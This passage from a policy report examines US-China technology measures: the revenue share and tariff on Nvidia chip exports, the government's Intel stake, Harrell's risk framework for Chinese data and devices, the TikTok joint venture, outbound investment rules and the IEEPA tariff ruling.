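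Rozenshtein asked Harrell whether Trump simply enjoyed extracting money from powerful people. Harrell declined to psychoanalyse the president, but said that Trump prefers to tax trade more and incomes less, and wrongly regards tariffs as free money for the United States. He said Trump might see the revenue share the same way. Harrell also conceded a point he had seen the investor Mark Cuban make online, that progressive Democrats had tried and failed for twenty years to get more tax out of big technology companies, and that Trump was perhaps now getting some.

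### The case for selling and the case against

The main argument for selling the H20 is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American chips. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, whose products will improve as their sales grow. The Biden administration had accepted a version of this argument and, according to Winter-Levy, tried to withhold the most powerful chips while allowing sales of weaker ones, to avoid pushing China into developing its own.

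Critics replied that China had already made that choice. Winter-Levy described their view that China was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its own chip industry and that being able to buy some more Nvidia chips would not slow it down. Egan added that China's state support had let it dominate critical minerals by making foreign competitors unprofitable. She doubted that American controls were the reason its technology companies were advancing.

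Egan also disputed that the H20 was obsolete. The chip is poor for training large models but very good for inference, which means running a model after training. Newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing during inference because they work through a problem at length before answering, and this takes a lot of high-bandwidth memory. China could not make this memory at the time, and other American controls stopped China from importing it, but the H20 came with it built in. Better inference could also help Chinese developers train their next models by letting them produce synthetic training data and run more experiments.

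Harrell took no side on these technical questions. He said he deferred to Egan and Winter-Levy "on all things AI" and would be watching whether the administration imposed similar charges on other exports. His objection to the payment does not depend on the H20's value to China, unlike the case for banning the chip, which the other two guests made.

Egan suggested renting the chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them. Trusted American cloud companies would own the chips, Chinese customers could use them remotely up to a limit, and the United States could cut off access if relations got worse. The United States could still collect revenue this way, but it would get none from sales if a security crisis forced it to stop selling chips.

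### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its H200 to approved customers in China, this time for 25 percent of the revenue, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel. The H200 is suited to training advanced models as well as running them. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would deny such licences and began reviewing applications case by case. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts worried that making H200s for China would leave less manufacturing capacity for American customers.

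The administration also changed how it would collect the money. The Constitution bans export taxes, so the administration had to present its share as an import duty, according to heise online's *AI Chips for China*. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff and are tested by an independent laboratory before going on to China. Almost all chips that stay in the United States are exempt from the tariff.

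This arrangement helps the government's case under the ban on licence fees, since customs officers now collect the money instead of BIS, though Dong considers the difference purely formal. But the arrangement also weakens the defence Harrell had outlined for the H20, because the H200s are actually shipped to China from the United States. Dong cites *Thames & Mersey*, where the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for exports because it was in effect a tax on exporting. She makes a similar argument about the tariff, which applies only because the government requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China.

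The tariff also has an odd legal basis. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. He cited American dependence on foreign chips but exempted nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use.

The tariff does no more for security than the 15 percent charge did. The licences, however, came with the kind of conditions that Harrell had said could address a threat, including limits on buyers and quantities. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) summarises details of 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Even with these limits, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May, about a quarter of the number requested. BIS was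 evidently stricter about quantities than about buyers, since the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November. If the 25 percent tariff applied to all of these sales, it brought in $600 million. Kress added that Nvidia had stopped the shipments and planned no more, but did not say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

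Beijing was at least partly responsible for the low sales. It restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An early sign of this came in 2025, when China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over fears that someone could track H20s or switch them off remotely.

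Beijing's restrictions on the chips weaken the argument that sales keep China dependent. Chinese companies needed the computing power, but their government was willing to hold them back to protect its own chip industry. The restrictions also mean the sales have so far helped Chinese AI less than the American approvals would have allowed. Washington cannot count on that to last, because Beijing can let the chips in whenever it wants.

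American policy has moved away from Egan's proposal to rent chips instead of selling them. The administration restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and days later, on 20 November, Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

### The Intel stake

On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Harrell wondered whether the revenue share would be a one-off or the start of something broader. He called Trump remarkably interventionist for a Republican president and mentioned that the government might take a stake in the chipmaker Intel. On 22 August 2025, three days after the episode came out, Trump announced that it had taken one. According to Grabenstein (2025), in *What you need to know about the government’s 10% stake in Intel*, the government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of about $8.9 billion.

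Earlier that month, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged ties to China. Trump later boasted that Tan had come to him hoping to save his job and had given the United States $10 billion, according to RealClearMarkets' *How the Federal Government Turned Intel Into a Puppet* (2026).

In a PBS NewsHour interview by Nawaz and Adams the day before the announcement, Harrell said he supported making more advanced chips in the United States, a goal shared by both parties that he had worked on in the Biden White House. But he doubted that a 10% government stake in Intel would turn the company around or bring manufacturing back to the United States.

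The CHIPS Act of 2022 funded grants for companies that built factories in the United States. Harrell said the Biden administration did not ask for shares in return, partly because it was unclear whether the law allowed it. He said the companies were also making chips profitably in Asia, and would have turned down the money and stayed there if asked for shares. He acknowledged that Intel was different because it had serious technical and business problems.

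Harrell also worried about how long the government would remain a shareholder. In the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, it took stakes in companies to get them through an emergency and planned to sell those stakes afterwards. Trump wanted to hold shares indefinitely, including in healthy companies. Harrell asked whether the government would favour companies in which it held shares over their competitors, and what political demands it would make of them.

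Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw more benefit in a government stake in Intel. He told Grabenstein that customers doubted Intel would survive, so they did not place the orders it needed, and that a government stake could restore their confidence. This is a good answer to Harrell's question about how the stake could help, though it depends on customers placing orders. Shivakumar shared the concern about what conditions the government would attach.

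LPE Project quotes Harrell as saying that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes in private companies far more often than it has in the past. A "colorable" claim is plausible enough to argue in court but not certain to win. Harrell also told PBS that the administration should explain its legal basis, since taking shares was not part of the original plan for the CHIPS Act. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could declare its deal with the government void.

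The Intel purchase did turn out to be the start of a broader policy. The Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, which is critical of that policy, counts 31 government equity deals, in industries from steel and critical minerals to nuclear power and quantum computing. It also says the rise in Intel's share price hardly vindicates the purchase. A higher price is good for taxpayers, but it doesn't resolve Harrell's doubt about whether the stake would get more chips made in the United States.

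## Limits on investment, data and Chinese technology

Besides controlling chip exports to China, the United States limits what Chinese companies can sell to Americans, what American data they can obtain, and which of them Americans can invest in. In *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Harrell argued that Washington had written its rules on data and technology one problem at a time and needed a common framework for them. In the previous year, it had restricted Chinese port cranes, limited some data transfers and drafted a ban on Chinese connected cars, which send data over the internet or take software updates from it. Because even toasters and thermostats now connect to the internet, he thought such rules could eventually affect a large part of ordinary trade with China.

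### The risks and the evidence

Harrell described four risks, starting with espionage. Chinese self-driving cars have reportedly covered more than 1.8 million miles on American roads, and their sensors record detailed images and locations. China could also use American data to train AI systems. Harrell said it might seek genetic datasets to gain an edge in parts of AI development, but he did not estimate how much they would help.

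Another risk is covert influence over public opinion. A Chinese-controlled smart television, for example, could show fewer advertisements from companies that have criticised China. Control of software could also help China mount cyberattacks on government networks and critical infrastructure. American officials had already warned infrastructure operators that recent Chinese intrusions might let China disrupt their systems during a conflict. China could also use connected devices to cause physical harm. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned that an adversary could take control of all its vehicles on American roads at once and cause crashes. Harrell thought such widespread attacks were unlikely outside a war.

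He also reported evidence against his own concern. He found no case in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 in which Beijing had clearly relied on a major international Chinese technology company. He suggested that such cases may still exist, since some details of past hacks remain secret. He also suggested that Beijing may wait until a company's products are hard to remove, because it knows that other countries would shut out any company it used this way.

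The second explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the record would likely be clean whether Beijing is waiting or has no such plans. It justifies more caution about equipment that takes years to replace, such as port cranes, than about gadgets people can throw away.

Harrell gave several reasons for acting without a proven case. One is that Chinese companies can collect huge amounts of data at little cost. TikTok alone had 150 million American users. Another is that Chinese law can compel companies to help the state. A 2017 law requires them to cooperate with national intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require them to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, almost certainly before fixing them. TikTok's chief executive told Congress that the company had never shared American users' data with the Chinese government and never would, but a legal order could override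 that promise.

The third reason is that companies keep control of their products through software updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike shut down computers around the world and probably caused $5 billion to $10 billion in damage. The failure was an accident at an American company, so it shows how much harm an update can do but is little evidence of how likely China is to cause such harm. Harrell noted that encryption and outside storage can protect data but do less to stop a company from sending malicious code.

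### Privacy first, and safeguards before bans

Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications networks and reached senior officials' communications, even though Washington had restricted Chinese network equipment. Harrell concluded that the government should focus mainly on a national privacy law and stronger cybersecurity for everyone, and use rules aimed at Chinese companies to supplement them. He reasoned that China would have less data to steal if American companies collected less.

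Harrell had already asked for a privacy law in *Combatting the Economic Threat from China*, his 2023 testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. He listed five ways China could get American data: hacking networks, controlling infrastructure such as cloud services, buying American companies, collecting data through apps and devices, and buying data from brokers. A ban on a Chinese app closes only one of these routes, and China may still be able to buy the same information from brokers.

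Harrell wanted the government to publish its criteria for judging the risk of products from China. His suggested criteria include the sensitivity and volume of the data, who controls the company, and whether the product serves critical infrastructure. They also include how widely people use the product, how easily they could replace it, whether its maker can send updates without oversight, and what safeguards are available.

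One of Harrell's examples was a robot vacuum cleaner designed in China. Its maps of the inside of a home are sensitive if the owner is a government official or a corporate executive. But the vacuum has no role in critical infrastructure, and its owner can easily buy another brand. Technical barriers could keep the maps from reaching China, and an outside auditor could check the software for malicious code. Harrell favoured safeguards like these for less risky products and bans only for more dangerous ones. Port cranes are much riskier by the same criteria. A single Chinese company, ZPMC, made 80 percent of the cranes at American cargo ports, and a port cannot quickly replace them.

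The criteria are not weighted, so two agencies could apply them to the same drone and disagree. Safeguards are also harder than the vacuum cleaner example suggests. An auditor would have to check every update, because a machine can receive new code after it passes inspection. For a cheap product, those checks could cost more than the sales are worth.

Harrell also wanted the government to find out how much Chinese technology Americans already use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that cloud companies identify their customers and those customers' owners, to help catch foreign hackers who rent American servers. Harrell suggested considering similar checks for app stores, so that the stores would know when they were distributing Chinese software. Such checks also matter for chip controls, because the November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips covers companies with a Chinese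 parent, and a cloud provider cannot follow it without knowing who owns its customers.

He also wanted the United States to develop shared standards with its allies. Japan was already promoting its own framework for trusted data flows, and American and European officials were working on security labels for connected devices.

### TikTok

TikTok is the biggest test of these ideas. In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring American app stores from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sells the app. Wang and Lee (2026), in *The Exception That Persists*, call this the first federal law that could remove a major social media platform from the American market.

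Harrell supported the law in his May 2024 testimony, saying it would help stop China from collecting sensitive data or covertly influencing American opinion through TikTok. In the Carnegie paper, he illustrated the risk of covert influence with a court filing in which the government said China could use TikTok's algorithm to interfere in American politics, including elections. The algorithm chooses which videos each user sees, so someone who controlled it could promote or suppress a subject without users noticing.

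The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump delayed its enforcement to allow time for a deal, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that the deal closed a year later. According to Outlook Business, new investors own half of the American joint venture, including Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi with 15 percent each. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1 percent, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent.

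ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, according to Caixin Global (2025). The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and is responsible for content moderation, while Oracle stores the data and audits compliance. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

The deal therefore combines a change of ownership with the kind of safeguards Harrell recommended for less risky products. It addresses data risks more convincingly than the risk of influence. Retraining can change what the algorithm recommends, but the venture still depends on technology that ByteDance owns. How well users are protected depends on how closely Oracle checks the code, including any later versions from ByteDance.

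In July 2026, government lawyers concluded that federal employees could again use TikTok on official devices, despite an earlier law against it. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt that the law was still in force, ByteDance still had its stake, and people were using the same app that officials had called a security threat. The House Select Committee on China scheduled the TikTok venture's security chief, Will Farrell, to testify in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026).

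### Free speech and the risk of imitation

Civil liberties groups opposed forcing a sale. Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union said on a Harvard panel, which Tech Policy Press transcribed, that "we have not seen any evidence of a real threat right now". The law professor Anupam Chander argued in the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the law's supporters had worried more about propaganda than espionage, citing Mike Gallagher, who co-sponsored it. A law against propaganda raises a harder free speech problem than one that protects data, because it is partly about which ideas reach people.

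Harrell answers that the United States has limited foreign ownership of its media for more than a century. In 1912 Congress barred foreigners from holding radio licences, and in 1985 Rupert Murdoch had to become an American citizen to buy television stations. But unlike apps, broadcasters use a limited number of frequencies that the government allocates. Harrell acknowledged that the United States had never directly banned foreign ownership of newspapers and magazines, which social media apps also resemble in some ways.

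Rozenshtein, the podcast host who interviewed Harrell about the H20, defended the TikTok law to the Harvard Gazette, saying that the threat was real even without evidence of manipulation and that the law was the best the United States could do. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but its ruling did not settle whether the public had seen enough evidence to justify it. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations urged officials to declassify what they knew or risk a public backlash and damage to America's standing as a defender of free speech. Harrell also criticised the government for generally failing to disclose specific cases of harm.

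Harrell also favored restraint for a commercial reason, because broad bans could give foreign governments a precedent for restricting American technology companies. The European Union considered limiting foreign ownership of some cloud providers in 2023 but later dropped the limits. Harrell thought Trump's tariff threats against Canada and Europe would make allies more worried about depending on American technology. China already imposes conditions on foreign companies. It let Tesla test advanced self-driving features only after Tesla agreed to work with the Chinese firm Baidu on data and mapping. Oracle now has a somewhat similar role at TikTok, which makes it harder for the United States to object when other countries demand a local partner.

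The Quincy Institute's *Banning TikTok*, a critique of earlier bills from 2023, also warned of retaliation against American software. One of the bills, the RESTRICT Act, would have written into law the Commerce Department's power to review foreign technology. The institute objected that the bill did not require officials to choose the least restrictive remedy. Harrell also wants Congress to write this power into law. His published criteria and preference for safeguards would answer much of the objection, but only if the law made them binding.

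### American investment in China

Harrell also saw a gap in the rules on investment. By early 2023, export controls could stop an American company from selling advanced chipmaking tools to China. But he told the House Financial Services Committee that no law clearly let the government review an American investment in a Chinese company developing its own tools. Officials did not have detailed information about what Americans had invested in China.

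Harrell considered much of this investment harmless and wanted outbound investment screening to start small, as CFIUS's screening of foreign purchases of American companies had. Investors would have to disclose certain investments in critical Chinese technology and supply chains, and the government could limit or block the few that posed a serious danger. He gave no estimate of how much Chinese companies depended on American money, so the case for disclosure was stronger than the case for extensive bans.

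He also reported gaps in CFIUS, where he was a non-voting observer in 2021 and 2022. A Chinese company that bought an American cloud business would face a review, but one that set up a new cloud business in the United States might not.

Biden's plan for outbound investment was similar to Harrell's. As CNAS (2024) described it, Americans would have to notify the government of some investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum technology, and could not make others. Harrell testified at a House hearing on the subject in January 2024. Members of both parties wanted rules for whole sectors, while several Republicans preferred sanctions on named companies, according to SIFMA's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China’s Military Might* (2024). The disagreement resembled the one over country-wide export controls and the Entity List.

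The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025 and cover whole sectors. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and extends the limits to countries such as Russia and Iran. It gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, and the 2025 rules stay in force until it does. The programme has grown much as Harrell suggested, from a narrow start to a broader system with clear authority from Congress.

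### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

The original investment rules and the restrictions on Chinese cars and bulk data transfers were all based on IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law. In 2020 courts ruled that the law did not let Trump ban TikTok, because it protects personal communications and the exchange of information. Harrell wrote in the Carnegie paper that IEEPA does not clearly authorise every safeguard officials might want. This is a serious problem for his approach, because the government may ban a product if it lacks the power to require an audit instead.

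In *How to Reform IEEPA* (2019), Harrell wrote that the law almost certainly let Trump order American companies to leave China. He assumed that it also allowed tariffs, and he opposed simply removing that power because a president might want a narrow tariff to move the supply chain for sensitive equipment out of a hostile country.

By January 2025 he was arguing the opposite. In *The Case Against IEEPA Tariffs* (2025), he pointed out that the law lets presidents "regulate" imports but never mentions tariffs or taxes, and that no president had used it to impose tariffs. He thought his most persuasive argument was the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise policies of major importance. Trump had proposed a tariff on all imports, and Harrell calculated that a 10 percent rate would amount to $300 billion a year in new taxes. He later represented 207 members of Congress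 in the case against the tariffs (Bateman and Harrell, *Trump’s $200 Billion Tariff Showdown at the Supreme Court*, 2025).

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise the tariffs. Harrell's side won, but the justices disagreed about whether the ruling needed the major questions doctrine, the argument he had thought most persuasive. Justice Gorsuch considered it necessary, while Justice Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough, according to the Supreme Court Case Tracker.

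The ruling does not directly threaten the technology rules. IEEPA explicitly lets the president prohibit imports and other dealings in foreign property, so a ban on Chinese cars fits its wording much better than a tariff does. Rules on apps and data are more vulnerable because IEEPA protects communications and information. A very broad ban on connected devices could also face a challenge under the major questions doctrine. These risks support Harrell's call for Congress to authorise the technology rules directly, as it has done for outbound investment.

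The 25 percent tariff on H200 chips is also unaffected because it is based on a different law, Section 232. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) quotes Harrell as saying that the other tariff laws "all require fact-finding". He thinks this is a good reason to make presidents use them.

His 2019 proposals would have brought more of this discipline to IEEPA. Presidents would publish an analysis of each measure's goals, costs and results, and the public could comment on new regulations. Congress would also have to approve any measure costing the economy more than $1 billion or $2 billion a year, but only after six months to a year, so that a president could still act quickly in a crisis. Trump's tariffs would easily have exceeded that threshold. Congress might not have voted much sooner than the Supreme Court ruled, but it would have had to decide whether it wanted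 the tariffs.
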